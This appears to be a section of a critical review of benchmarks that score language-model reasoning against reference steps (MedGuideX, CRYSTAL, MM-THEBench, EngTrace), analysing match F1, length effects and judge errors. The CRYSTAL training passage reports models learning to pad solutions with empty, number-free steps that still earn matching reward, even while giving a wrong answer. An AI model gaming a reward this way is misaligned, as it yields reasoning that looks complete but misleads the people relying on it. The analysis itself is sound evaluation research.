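Shen, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *MedGuideX*, report a larger reversal on the same 897 test cases. GPT-5 diagnosed 55.0% of them correctly with a recall of 50.8%, while MedGuideX-9B, their much smaller model, diagnosed 41.4% correctly with a recall of 62.8%. They trained it on questions generated from clinical guidelines, with reasoning that states each condition in the guideline's decision rule. Its training included none of MedCaseReasoning's case reports, so its higher recall did not come from imitating the references.

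Two physicians compared the models' reasoning on 30 cases that both models had diagnosed correctly, without knowing which model wrote which text. Leaving out ties, they preferred MedGuideX for completeness in 92% of comparisons, for faithfulness to the evidence in 85%, for validity in 79% and for clarity in 52%. These percentages and the overall figure of 76.86% fit counts of 36 out of 39, 17 out of 20, 23 out of 29 and 17 out of 33, respectively. If each physician judged 20 cases, as the paper describes, they saw a difference in completeness almost every time but rated the two texts equally faithful about half the time. GPT-5's lower recall therefore reflected a difference that the doctors noticed, more often an omission than a conflict with the evidence.

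The study is small, and Shen and colleagues were testing their own model. They also capped outputs at 1,024 tokens, which may have affected the two models differently. GPT-5's recall reflects only the reasoning it wrote when asked. Wu and colleagues considered this kind of text too incomplete to score for o3.

Yang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases*, tested 15 models on 1,089 case reports with images, revealing each case in stages. LLM judges gave each diagnosis 0 to 2 points. They also split the reference reasoning into single facts and measured the share that the model mentioned ("fact recall"). GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort led on both, with 1.140 points and a fact recall of 0.599. Gemini 3 Pro and the open model Qwen3-VL-32B had nearly the same fact recall (0.527 and 0.524), although Gemini's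 diagnoses scored much higher (1.038 against 0.718).

The study also has a "hallucination" score, which it defines as the share of a model's facts that the reference does not support. Read literally, this would penalise any true fact that the case report leaves out. The judge seems to have applied the definition more loosely, because Gemini 3 Pro's hallucination score was 0.085 and its share of "valid" facts was 0.412, so about half of its facts were apparently neither valid nor hallucinated. Without knowing what those facts were, we can't treat the score as a measure of false statements in the way we can with MedR-Bench's factuality score.

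*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) found much closer agreement on individual cases. It scored ten models on their diagnoses and on how closely their reasoning matched an expert panel's, and the two scores never differed by three points or more in 3,033 combinations of case and model. The paper concludes that this rules out superficial pattern-matching. But the models wrote their reasoning to justify the diagnoses they gave, so a model that names the panel's diagnosis will tend to cite the same evidence as the panel, however it arrived at the answer.

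## CRYSTAL: short answers and long reference chains in visual questions

CRYSTAL is a 2026 benchmark of questions about images. Language models wrote its reference reasoning and, like the doctors who wrote the case reports, already had the answer when they did so. Their lists of steps were about twice as long as those from most of the tested models. Barrios and Jin see this as a fault in the tested models, which they say "cherry-pick" a few safe steps and leave out the rest. Most of their evidence for this follows from how the score is calculated.

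### References from models that knew the answer

CRYSTAL has 6,372 questions from five older benchmarks. Nearly half are mathematics problems with diagrams, almost a third come from ScienceQA, and the rest are about photographs and charts. For each question, four open models (Qwen2.5-VL-72B, InternVL3-76B, Gemma3-27B and Llama-4-Maverick) received the image, the question and the correct answer, and listed reasoning steps that supported the answer. Software then grouped steps with similar meanings and kept the most central step of each group. A fifth model and then a person checked that the steps were sound, matched the image and led to the answer. Fewer than 5% of the questions had to go through the process again. The references average 11.6 steps and range from 3 to 42.

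None of these checks tests whether a step is necessary. Barrios and Jin wanted minimal lists, but merging four lists works against that because the result can include steps that only one of the four models produced. They describe no rule that several models must agree on a step before it is kept.

The reference writers and the tested models also received different instructions. The reference writers' published prompt for photographs included the line "15-20 items is typical". The tested models were instructed to study the image silently, keep their internal reasoning to themselves and give enough steps to make the answer evident "without filler", so they wrote short justifications.

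A solver would have no reason to write some of the reference steps. One question asks how many bars stand at the fourth tick of a chart. The first six reference steps find the label and count three bars. The seventh checks that the count matches the expected answer, which only the reference writers knew, and the eighth is "Return the numeric value." In a science question about a turbine, two reference steps both say that the test measured electricity, not weight or ease of turning. A model that makes this point once can match only one of them.

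### Match F1 and the order penalty

Match F1 uses one-to-one matching with a cosine threshold of 0.35. Software accepts the most similar pair of steps first, sets both aside, and continues until no remaining pair reaches the threshold. If a model wrote p steps, the reference has r steps and m pairs match, then

F1 = 2m ÷ (p + r)

The benchmark score is the average F1 over all questions. Since every match uses up one step from each list, m cannot be larger than the shorter list, so

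F1 ≤ 2 × min(p, r) ÷ (p + r)

A model that writes five perfect steps can score at most 10 ÷ 17 = 0.59 against a twelve-step reference, while one that writes ten perfect steps can score up to 20 ÷ 22 = 0.91.

Ordered Match F1 lowers the score when the matched steps come in a different order from the reference. It takes the largest set of matched steps that are in the same order in both lists and divides its size by m. With this share called s,

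Ordered Match F1 = F1 × (0.7 + 0.3 × s)

If a model's five matched steps correspond to reference steps 1, 2, 4, 3 and 5, four of the five are in order, so s is 0.8 and the model keeps 94% of its F1.

Barrios and Jin conclude from this measure that no model preserves a coherent order of reasoning. GPT-5-mini, for instance, matched about seven steps per question and had an average s of 0.560, while seven steps in random order would average about 0.50. The score is probably this low because many of the steps are separate observations about a picture, which can come in any order, rather than because GPT-5-mini lists its reasons almost at random. Someone identifying a stop sign, for example, can notice the white border or the octagonal shape first. Wrong pairings between similar steps would scramble the order further.

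### How much of the reversal is length

Barrios and Jin tested 20 models, and several of the makers have since released newer ones. The table shows eight of the 20. Its last column, which does not come from Barrios and Jin, is a rough estimate of the highest possible Match F1, calculated from the average numbers of steps.

| Model | Accuracy | Steps | Precision | Recall | Match F1 | Estimated ceiling |
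|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.99% | 5.29 | 0.925 | 0.479 | 0.612 | 0.63 |
| GPT-5-mini | 55.59% | 7.57 | 0.978 | 0.669 | 0.773 | 0.79 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.95% | 17.10 | 0.701 | 0.765 | 0.673 | 0.81 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 51.21% | 5.76 | 0.892 | 0.498 | 0.612 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 49.22% | 10.56 | 0.819 | 0.704 | 0.718 | 0.95 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 47.35% | 4.64 | 0.974 | 0.416 | 0.564 | 0.57 |
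| Gemma3-4B | 28.65% | 5.72 | 0.878 | 0.506 | 0.618 | 0.66 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 24.66% | 3.94 | 0.961 | 0.370 | 0.512 | 0.51 |

GPT-5 had the highest accuracy of all 20 models, and GPT-5-mini had the highest Match F1. Their accuracy differs by only 2.4 points, but with this many questions the difference is probably real. Gemma3-4B answered half as many questions correctly as GPT-5 but had a slightly higher Match F1.

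The ceilings explain most of this. GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 Instant all scored within about 0.02 of their estimated ceilings. If every step GPT-5 wrote had matched, it would still have scored only about 0.63, far below GPT-5-mini's actual score. GPT-5-mini ranks higher because it wrote about two more steps per question. Gemma3-4B also wrote slightly more steps than GPT-5, but fell slightly further below its ceiling.

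These ceilings are approximate, because the average of the ceilings for individual questions is not the same as the ceiling for a question of average length. LLaVA's score is slightly above its estimated ceiling, which would be impossible on any single question. Factors other than length limited the scores of Qwen3-VL-32B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which wrote enough to score much higher than they did.

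Across all 20 models, though, the number of steps strongly predicts Match F1, with a rank correlation of 0.94. The rank correlation between accuracy and Match F1 is 0.68, which is too high to fit the claim in the paper's supplement that accuracy and reasoning quality are "largely orthogonal". Both correlations are calculated from the published table.

The case for cherry-picking is that 19 of the 20 models had higher precision than recall. But on any one question,

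precision ÷ recall = (m ÷ p) ÷ (m ÷ r) = r ÷ p

Precision and recall count the same matches, so precision is higher whenever a model writes fewer steps than the reference contains and matches at least one, whatever the steps say. The 19 models all averaged fewer than 11.6 steps, while the one exception, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 17.10. The finding that cherry-picking is nearly universal therefore means only that nearly every model wrote fewer steps than the reference contains.

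Someone has to read a short solution to judge whether it leaves out anything important. Barrios and Jin give an example in which Qwen3-VL-32B compares the shaded areas of three equal squares. In six steps, it works out that each shaded area is a quarter of its square and concludes that the areas are equal. All six steps match, but the reference has 31, so recall is 0.194 and F1 is 0.324. Barrios and Jin criticise the model for omitting the midpoints, the construction of diagonals and the proofs that triangles are congruent. But if the model read the figures correctly, its six steps are a complete argument without these.

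### What the replies answer

Barrios and Jin anticipate the objection that the references are too long. They point out that Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did not help write them, reached a recall of 0.765. This is good evidence that the reference steps are not specific to the four models that wrote them. GPT-5-mini's top score is also evidence against the scores simply favoring models that helped write the references, since no OpenAI model did. But a step can be easy to think of and still be unnecessary. Gemini wrote 17 steps per question and answered fewer questions correctly than GPT-5, which wrote five.

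CRYSTAL also tests five models with four sentence encoders (the networks that produce the vectors), at five thresholds each. The models rank in the same order in all 20 settings, so the ranking does not depend on a quirk of one encoder. This doesn't rule out an effect of length, because each model's number of steps and its ceiling are the same in every setting. A ranking largely determined by length should therefore also be stable.

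Barrios and Jin treat this stability as indirect evidence that the matches agree with human judgment. They chose the encoder with the highest average Match F1, 0.520 compared with 0.471 to 0.479 for the others. An encoder that finds more matches may just be more lenient, so a higher average is a weak reason to prefer it.

### What a match is worth

Barrios and Jin also tested the encoder's similarity scores directly against human judgment. They took 100 pairs of steps from the results of three models, about a third each with low, middle and high similarity. One person, who could not see the scores, judged whether the two steps in each pair meant the same thing.

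| Cosine similarity | Pairs | Encoder's decision | Person disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.20 | 33 | no match | 0 |
| 0.20 to 0.35 | 14 | no match | 0 |
| 0.35 to 0.50 | 19 | match | 6 |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 25 | match | 9 |
| 0.70 and above | 9 | match | 1 |

Overall agreement was 84%, but all 16 disagreements were false matches, and the encoder had proposed only 53 matches. The person therefore rejected 30% of the proposed matches, with a 95% interval from about 20% to 44%. Barrios and Jin stress that the encoder never matched unrelated steps below the threshold, but this is true by definition because it rejects every pair below the threshold. The 47 pairs it rejected included no true matches, so it missed none in this sample.

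Raising the threshold to 0.50 would hardly help, since 10 of the 34 pairs above that level were also false matches. The sample has a higher share of difficult pairs than a random one would, so the rate in ordinary scoring may be lower. Still, the false matches make GPT-5-mini's precision of 0.978 look doubtful as a measure of agreement. When a reference has a dozen statements about the same picture, every model step has many chances to reach a cosine of 0.35 with one of them.

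A step can also be wrong even when it truly matches a reference step. In one of the paper's geometry examples, MiniCPM-v2.6-8B identifies two equal sides of a triangle but wrongly concludes that the triangle is equilateral. It then brings in an unrelated regular hexagon and answers 60° instead of 90°. All three of its steps count as matches, for a precision of 1.000. Its F1 is only 0.214 because the reference has 25 steps. The sound solution about the three squares also had a precision of 1.000, and its F1 was higher only because of the lengths of the step lists.

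A penalty for length can even be mistaken for the detection of errors. Gemma3-12B wrote eight steps about a savings chart, and the reference has six. Six reference steps can match at most six of the eight, so precision could not have exceeded 0.75 even if every number had been right. The response scored exactly 0.75, which Barrios and Jin attribute to its two errors, a misread value and a miscalculated average.

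In the paper's supplement, all 12 solutions shown with scores are exactly at their length ceilings, including those with false steps, so we could calculate their F1 from the two step counts alone. These are chosen examples, though, and many models' average scores are below their ceilings.

In the example of the three game consoles, by contrast, the low score of 0.15 did point to bad reasoning. LLaVA-v1.6-7B correctly chose the middle console as the smallest but described it as larger than the others. If it had written its usual four steps against a reference of twelve, it would have scored 0.50 with four matches and 0.125 with one. A score of 0.15 would then be too low for brevity to explain, and would suggest that most of its steps matched nothing in the reference.

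That is a good reason to read the solution, and reading it reveals the contradiction. The score alone could not have revealed it, because "the middle console is larger" and "the middle console is smaller" differ in one word, and their cosine would very likely be well above 0.35. A low score is a more useful warning when it is low compared with the ceiling for that solution's length. Even then, it misses cases like the equilateral triangle, where false steps match.

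### Rewarding a model for matching

Barrios and Jin also used the matches to train models. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model writes several solutions to the same question and is trained to make those with above-average rewards more likely. The references for the 30,312 training questions came from the same four models but did not go through the later checks. In the supplement, Barrios and Jin call these references "expert-generated", although no person reviewed them.

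The simplest reward depends on the answer and its format. The new reward, which Barrios and Jin call the Causal Process Reward, also depends on the steps:

reward = 0.65 + 0.35 × F1 if the answer is right

reward = 0.3 × 0.35 × F1 if the answer is wrong

A right answer with no matching steps earns 0.65, and a wrong answer with perfectly matching steps earns 0.105. Barrios and Jin call the reward multiplicative because a wrong answer multiplies the credit for steps by 0.3. They compared it with a sum of rewards for format, answer and steps. In a staged version, the model first trains on answers alone and then on the new reward, starting with questions that have short references. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

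| Reward | Accuracy | Match F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.85% | 0.480 | 0.898 | 0.347 |
| Answers only | 44.30% | 0.429 | 0.803 | 0.308 |
| Sum of separate rewards | 44.92% | 0.426 | 0.983 | 0.284 |
| New reward | 41.40% | 0.633 | 0.975 | 0.489 |
| New reward, staged | 47.52% | 0.633 | 0.963 | 0.493 |

Rewarding answers alone raised accuracy by 4.45 points and lowered Match F1 by 0.051. Shorter solutions probably don't explain the drop in Match F1 here, because they should have lowered recall more than precision, and both fell by about 11%. The model seems to have written about as many steps as before, but fewer of them resembled the reference. This is the clearest sign in these results that training for answers can move a model away from the reference reasoning. It doesn't show that the reasoning got worse, because the model may only have changed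 its wording. Both this run and the one with summed rewards broke down by step 1,500, so the table shows their best results before then.

The staged version raised both scores. Compared with rewarding answers alone, it raised accuracy by 3.2 points, while the new reward without stages lowered accuracy by 2.9 points, so the gain depended on the staging. On held-out training questions, raising the weight on the steps from 0.35 to 0.80 cut accuracy from 82.70% to 74.81% and left Match F1 almost unchanged (0.728 and 0.721).

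Most of the gain in Match F1 came with longer solutions. Qwen's solutions grew from an average of 3.73 steps to 5.10, and those of InternVL3.5-4B, which also trained with the staged version, grew from 3.75 to 9.49. InternVL's recall rose from 0.325 to 0.811, while its precision stayed almost the same (0.895 and 0.903). Its Match F1 rose by 0.401, from 0.432 to 0.833, and the estimated ceiling for solutions of these lengths rose by about 0.41. InternVL's accuracy also rose, from 37.61% to 45.76%, but Barrios and Jin did not report a run of that model with rewards for answers alone, so we can't tell how much the steps contributed.

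Some of the extra steps add no reasoning. One question is whether the smallest planet is made mainly of rock. Before training, Qwen wrote that the smallest planet is Mercury and that Mercury is mainly rock, which is enough to answer the question. It then answered "A" instead of "true", and the grader marked it wrong. After training, it answered "true", so the improvement in accuracy came from the format of the answer. It also wrote eight steps, including "Compare the volumes" and, later, "Compare the volume of Mercury to other planets", and its F1 rose from 0.333 to 0.889.

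In another example, training made the solution worse. A circle of radius 5 fits inside a rectangle twice as long as it is wide, and the task is to find the rectangle's area. The untrained model calculated a width of 10 and a length of 20, and answered 200. The trained model wrote steps such as "Determine the width of the rectangle" without any numbers, and answered 100. All six of its steps still counted as matches.

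The reward could not have discouraged this. To save time in training, Barrios and Jin replaced the sentence encoder with a count of shared words:

similarity = shared words ÷ √(words in one step × words in the other)

Two steps can match if their similarity is above 0.3. For example, the invented reference step "The area of the rectangle is 20 × 10 = 200" has nine words and numbers. The empty step "Find the area of the rectangle" has six words and shares five of them, for a similarity of 5 ÷ √54 = 0.68. Changing the 200 to 100 would not change the similarity. Barrios and Jin acknowledge that this kind of reward cannot enforce correct numbers.

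Other training methods reward matches in similar ways. *R1-VL* (2025) rewards solutions that contain key steps of the reference, and adds a separate reward for completeness and logical consistency. *DRT* combines answer correctness with step recall, which an LLM judge counts. It also adds a bonus for covering enough of the reference, because earlier training on compact solutions had made the model's attempts too similar to learn from. Step recall on its own never falls when a model adds a step, so it discourages extra steps even less than F1 does.

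### Shorter references and a judge

A benchmark with shorter references produces the opposite pattern. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) collected 1,340 questions about images and videos for *MM-THEBench*. Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the reference steps, and people then revised them for correctness, completeness and necessity. These references average 4.17 steps, about a third as many as CRYSTAL's.

An LLM judge, Qwen3-32B, divides each model's reasoning text into steps. For each reference step, it then looks for a model step with the same meaning. Its instructions require a matching step to also be factually correct or logically consistent, so the false claim about the equilateral triangle should not count as a match. However, the judge cannot see the images and has to rely on the reference for what they contain.

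The table shows results for the questions about images.

| Model | Text scored | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | thinking text | 70.62% | 23.38% | 58.34% | 31.83% |
| GPT-5 | steps in its answer | 67.87% | 39.56% | 59.19% | 46.17% |
| o3 | steps in its answer | 65.55% | 37.50% | 59.57% | 44.77% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | thinking text | 61.07% | 25.56% | 53.61% | 33.24% |

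All 14 models had higher recall than precision, and GPT-5 seems to include unnecessary steps here. On CRYSTAL, it seemed to leave out half of the necessary steps, with a precision of 0.925 and a recall of 0.479. The questions, prompts and matching rules differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. But CRYSTAL's references are nearly three times as long, which is a more plausible explanation for the contrast than a change in how GPT-5 reasons.

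The most accurate model, Qwen3-VL-235B, ranked only seventh on F1. It covered about as many reference steps as GPT-5 but had lower precision. The judge read Qwen's whole thinking text but only the steps GPT-5 wrote in its answer, because GPT-5's developer does not release its thinking text. DeepSeek-R1's clinical reasoning changed rank for the same reason. Claude Opus 4.1 is a fairer comparison, since the judge read its thinking text too. It was 9.5 points less accurate than Qwen but had a slightly higher F1, so a small reversal remains. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F1, but Huang and colleagues do not treat this as evidence of better reasoning, because Gemini had drafted the references.

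To check the judge, people repeated its scoring on 300 cases. The accuracy they measured was within one percentage point of the judge's figure, and Huang and colleagues describe the differences in step scores as small. But they compared overall scores, which can agree even when the judge and the people disagree on many individual steps, as long as the errors cancel out.

The benchmark also has a more direct measure of bad reasoning. The judge checks each answer against a list of requirements for the question. When the model fails one, the judge decides whether the cause was a hallucination, meaning a claim that the facts, the image or the earlier steps do not support. It found hallucinations in the reasoning for fewer than 15% of correct answers and more than 30% of wrong ones. In the appendix, which covers eight models, between 48.5% and 64.9% of answers with hallucinations about what is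 in the image were wrong, compared with 65.1% to 85.2% of answers with errors of reasoning. These figures contradict Huang and colleagues' claim that hallucinations about the image rarely lead to wrong answers.

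## EngTrace: nearly perfect answers, different derivations

CRYSTAL's Match F1 depended heavily on how many steps a model wrote. For problems with numerical solutions, a grader can look for particular values instead of pairing sentences. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) provides engineering problems that can be graded this way. The October 2026 revision covers 24,750 responses by 11 models. The five most accurate models have nearly the same final-answer accuracy, but their derivations differ in how much of the reference they show and how often they contain arithmetic errors.

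### Problems with exact intermediate values

EngTrace has 150 templates, 30 each in chemical, civil, electrical, industrial and mechanical engineering. The templates are programs like FinChain's, and each supplies 15 randomly drawn problems, for a total of 2,250.

One template generates problems about how long a set of pumps will last. In an example with invented numbers, two identical pumps run in parallel, each lasts 2,000 hours on average, and the system works until both have failed. Under the template's assumption of a constant failure rate, a pump that is still running has the same expected remaining life as a new one. In the reference solution, the average time to the first failure is 2,000 ÷ 2 = 1,000 hours, and adding the surviving pump's expected 2,000 hours gives 3,000. In other problems from the same template, three pumps run in series and the solution has different steps. The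 random draw changes the steps as well as the numbers in 92 of the 150 templates.

Gull and colleagues rerun the program to get every intermediate value exactly, without extracting it from text. Their milestones are the computed values that appear in the reference but not in the question. These include the final answer when it is a number, so the pump problem has two milestones, 1,000 and 3,000.

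Three experts in the relevant branch reviewed each template, solving one problem by hand before they could see the reference solution. Each expert also reviewed four deliberately damaged templates, mixed in with the branch's 30 real ones, and rejected all four. If an expert rejected a real template, the same three reviewed it again until all of them approved it. This is good evidence that the reference values are correct, but it doesn't mean every valid solution has to include them.

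### How the evaluator works

The evaluator first checks the final answer. It accepts a number if

|c × answer − target| ≤ 0.002 × |target|

or if the difference is no more than one unit in the last digit of either number. The factor c is 1 or a common unit conversion such as 1,000 or 60, so an answer in kilonewtons can match a target in newtons. The check ignores signs, because conventions differ, and it limits the last-digit allowance for a coarsely rounded answer to 1% of the target. Seventeen templates prescribe the rounding, and there the digits must match exactly. A correct answer scores 1, a partly correct one 0.5 and a wrong one 0. Accuracy is the average.

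Next, the evaluator searches the whole response for each milestone and accepts any value within 0.5% of it, again allowing for unit conversions. It ignores wording and order, both of which affect FinChain's alignment score.

If any milestones remain unmatched, an LLM judge, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro, reads the response and labels each of them "reached", "not needed" or "missing". Only those it labels "reached" earn credit:

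coverage = (milestones matched + milestones judged reached) ÷ all milestones

A valid alternative route therefore loses credit for the milestones it bypasses. Gull and colleagues chose this scoring because of a test on 88 false milestones, made by multiplying real values by 1.37. The judge labelled none of them "reached", but it labelled 22 "not needed".

Finally, software recalculates the arithmetic shown in the response and flags any result that is not a correct rounding. For example, 0.92979 to the power 2/3 is 0.95263 to five decimals, so the check accepts 0.9526 but flags 0.95300. It found no errors in the 6,875 calculations it checked in the reference solutions. The LLM judge also reviews the steps that the software did not flag. Neither the flags nor the judge's verdicts on those steps affect the accuracy or coverage scores.

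### Scoring one response

Gull and colleagues work through a response by Qwen3-235B to a question about the viscosity of sulfur hexafluoride gas at 430 K. The question supplies the formula

μ = 2.6693 × 10⁻⁶ × √(M × T) ÷ (σ² × Ω)

with M = 146.06 g/mol, T = 430 K, σ = 5.128 Å and Ω = 1.1895. The reference has seven milestones.

| Milestone | Reference value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| M × T | 62,805.8 | matched, as 62.8058 |
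| σ² | 26.2964 | judged reached |
| Denominator, σ² × Ω | 31.28 | judged reached |
| Numerator | 0.00066896 | judged missing |
| Viscosity | 2.13862 × 10⁻⁵ | judged missing |
| Energy parameter of the gas | 222.1 | judged not needed |
| Reduced temperature | 1.9361 | judged not needed |

The model's answer was 6.762 × 10⁻⁵, more than three times the target, so it scored 0 for accuracy. Its coverage was 3/7, or 0.43. The arithmetic check flagged the last division because the numbers shown give 6.763 × 10¹³.

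The formula's constant requires grams per mole and ångströms, but Qwen converted to kilograms and metres, so M × T became 62.8058 and the denominator became 3.128 × 10⁻¹⁹. These values are correct in their own units but unusable in this formula. Because the scoring allowed for unit conversions, the response earned credit for them even though they made its answer wrong.

The narrow tolerance prevented another undeserved match. Qwen's numerator, 2.1155 × 10⁻⁵, was 1.1% below the correct viscosity, so it would have counted as the final answer under a 2% tolerance.

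### A lost credit and an undetected error

Coverage can also be low for a sound solution. In a problem from mechanical engineering, a fluid has the velocity components u = −xy and v = x² − 2y², and the task is to find its vorticity, a measure of local rotation, at the point (1.3, 1.1). The formula is

vorticity = ∂v/∂x − ∂u/∂y

The reference evaluates the two derivatives at the point, getting 2.6 and −1.3, and subtracts to get 3.9. One model simplified first, writing the vorticity as 2x − (−x) = 3x, and then calculated 3 × 1.3 = 3.9. This derivation is correct and arguably neater, but it does not include 2.6 or −1.3, so its coverage is 1/3. The judge labelled both values "not needed", which earned no credit.

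The opposite case is a solution to a problem about water flowing in a rectangular channel, whose hydraulic radius R is the area A divided by the wetted perimeter P. Gull and colleagues took a correct solution and changed one line from "R = A / P = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m" to "R = P / A = 6.48 / 7.5 = 0.864 m". The formula is now inverted, but the numbers are unchanged, so every milestone matches, the arithmetic passes and the final answer is correct. When shown the altered step, GPT-5 and Grok 4.6 labelled it a conceptual error, but MiMo-V2.5-Pro did not.

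### Accuracy and coverage for the 11 models

None of the 11 models was used to develop the evaluator or to act as a judge. The last column leaves out the milestones the judge labelled "not needed", so it comes closer to measuring whether a solution reached the values its own route required.

| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Coverage without unneeded milestones |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.988 | 0.899 | 0.982 |
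| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.987 | 0.922 | 0.984 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.980 | 0.912 | 0.973 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.972 | 0.912 | 0.966 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.969 | 0.892 | 0.972 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 0.969 | 0.897 | 0.962 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.950 | 0.900 | 0.946 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.942 | 0.884 | 0.959 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.917 | 0.881 | 0.953 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.899 | 0.892 | 0.956 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.872 |

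The top five models are within 1.9 points of each other in accuracy, and only three of the ten pairs among them differ significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. A better model could score only slightly higher on these problems. GPT-5.4, a larger model that Gull and colleagues tested on a fifth of the problems, scored 0.997 with reasoning turned on, while the top five scored between 0.967 and 0.990 on the same problems.

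GLM-5.3 returned 99 empty responses, which count as wrong. Excluding them would raise its accuracy to about 0.994, so it ranks seventh mostly because of missing answers.

Several pairs of models in the table rank in opposite order on accuracy and coverage. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, for instance, is first on accuracy and fifth on coverage. But none of these reversals is statistically significant. Coverage differs significantly in 15 of the 55 pairs of models, and in all 15 the model with higher coverage is also more accurate.

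Claude Sonnet 5's lead over DeepSeek in coverage depends on how the score treats derivations that differ from the reference. If only direct matches count, Claude leads by 0.903 to 0.861, a significant difference. Adding the judge's credits narrows the lead to 0.922 against 0.899, which is not significant. Excluding the milestones a solution didn't need leaves the two models practically level. The gap seems to arise because DeepSeek bypassed more of the reference's values, rather than because it failed to find values it needed.

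The judge sometimes excuses a solution for omitting values it should contain. This may have made the models look too similar, since it would help DeepSeek more, which had more unmatched milestones. But the judge can also be too strict. Pairs of experts read a sample of its "missing" verdicts on the 11 models, and in 33 of their 96 readings they found that the solution didn't need the milestone.

Gull and colleagues therefore interpret coverage as a measure of how much of the reference derivation a model shows, not how sound its reasoning is. Coverage does not simply reflect length, though, since among responses to the same template, ten additional displayed numbers go with a rise of only 0.002.

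An earlier version of EngTrace, with 90 templates and 27 models, appeared to show a sharper disagreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy (65.41%), while DeepSeek-R1 had the highest F1 for matching steps (44.41%). Gull and colleagues described this as a trade-off between numerical precision and fidelity to the reference. They later compared a similar step-matching evaluator with the new one on 281 responses that experts had marked right or wrong. The step-matching evaluator's verdict on the final answer matched the experts' 74.7% of the time, and the new evaluator's matched 98.6% of the time. Grading errors may therefore explain some of the low accuracy in the earlier version, and perhaps some of the trade-off. We can't tell how much by comparing the two sets of results, because the models and many of the problems also changed.

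### Slips behind correct answers

Claude and DeepSeek differ far more in their arithmetic. The check flagged at least one calculation in 14.3% of Claude's correct answers but in only 0.6% of DeepSeek's. An expert reviewed up to 20 flags per model and confirmed 171 of 189 as real errors, including 19 of 20 for Claude and all six for DeepSeek, but only 12 of 19 for GLM-5.3-Flash.

A model that displays more calculations has more chances to be flagged. If each displayed calculation has an independent chance q of containing a slip, a response with k calculations has

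chance of at least one flag = 1 − (1 − q)^k

With q = 1%, a response that shows three calculations has a 3% chance of a flag, and one that shows 15 has a 14% chance. A response that states only the results has no chance of a flag. The number of digits also affects whether a calculation is flagged. In the earlier example, 0.953 for the power would have passed, but 0.95300 did not.

By this formula, the amount of arithmetic could explain the whole gap only if Claude displayed about 26 times as many calculations as DeepSeek. That is hard to believe, because Claude's visible solutions seem to have been only about 60% longer, based on subtracting the typical number of hidden reasoning tokens from the typical total. So Claude's visible arithmetic probably contains more slips, but a fair comparison would need the number of flags per checked calculation.

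Where a model does its arithmetic may also affect how often its correct answers are flagged. The evaluator reads the response but not any separate thinking text, so it can't see slips that a model makes and corrects there before writing a clean solution. When Gull and colleagues turned on reasoning for GPT-5.4, the share of its correct answers that were flagged fell from 11.7% to 2.7%.

Qwen3-235B has no thinking mode, so all its written work is visible. The check flagged 23.2% of its correct answers, yet its coverage, 0.892, was almost the same as DeepSeek's. Slips like these barely affect coverage because most are too small to break a match. The flagged value 0.95300 is 0.04% off, well within the 0.5% tolerance. Under a strict definition, one such error makes a solution unsound, although an error in the fourth decimal might not matter to an engineer. The flag rate alone doesn't distinguish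 harmless rounding from a larger mistake that later steps happened to cancel.

### Wrong answers that follow much of the reference

Responses with wrong answers can still have substantial coverage. To find out how much of it is coincidence, Gull and colleagues compared the same responses with the milestones of another problem from the same template. The share of those milestones that match is the chance floor. The table shows the four models with the lowest accuracy, and the "stated" column counts only direct matches.

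| Model | Wrong answers | Milestones stated | Chance floor | Answers that reached every milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 116 | 54.8% | 9.9% | 18.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 174 | 51.5% | 11.6% | 16.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 173 | 58.6% | 17.5% | 24.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 335 | 45.5% | 11.7% | 14.6% |

Responses with wrong answers contained between 46% and 59% of the milestones, at least three times as many as chance would produce. A model that fails at the last step and one that fails at the start both score zero on accuracy, but coverage can distinguish them.

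A wrong answer can reach every milestone, even though the final answer is usually one of them, partly because the answer check is stricter than the milestone check. On the templates that prescribe rounding, an answer within 0.2% of the target can count as wrong and still match the milestone. Of the 240 wrong answers on these templates, 108 were that close. Claude gave only 20 wrong answers, and 11 of them reached every milestone.

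Expert readings are consistent with the idea that many wrong answers are mostly right. In a sample of 137 wrong answers from four models, a majority of the experts attributed 87 to calculation errors, 23 to a wrong formula or principle, and 13 to a wrong setup or assumption. Wrong formulas were much more common on the advanced problems than on the easy ones. Two of the four models, GPT-5.4 mini and Gemma 4 26B, answered without reasoning in this sample but with it in the main results, so the share of each error type does not apply exactly to the table above.

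Coverage also depends on where in the solution the mistake occurs. If a model calculated the first pump failure at 1,100 hours instead of 1,000 and then correctly added 2,000, neither value would match the reference and its coverage would be zero. If it found 1,000 and then added incorrectly, its coverage would be half. *PhysElite* (2026), a benchmark of olympiad physics problems, instead grades each step of the model's own derivation and gives half credit for a correct idea with a local error.

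### What the evaluator misses

To test the evaluator, Gull and colleagues had 15 experts label every step in 300 responses by five other models. In responses with correct answers, 175 of the 178 faulty steps were calculation slips. The arithmetic check and the judge's review of steps together found 36% of these faulty steps, and 70% of their flags were right. At those rates, correct answers contain nearly twice as many faulty steps as the checks flag, so a solution with no flags may still be unsound.

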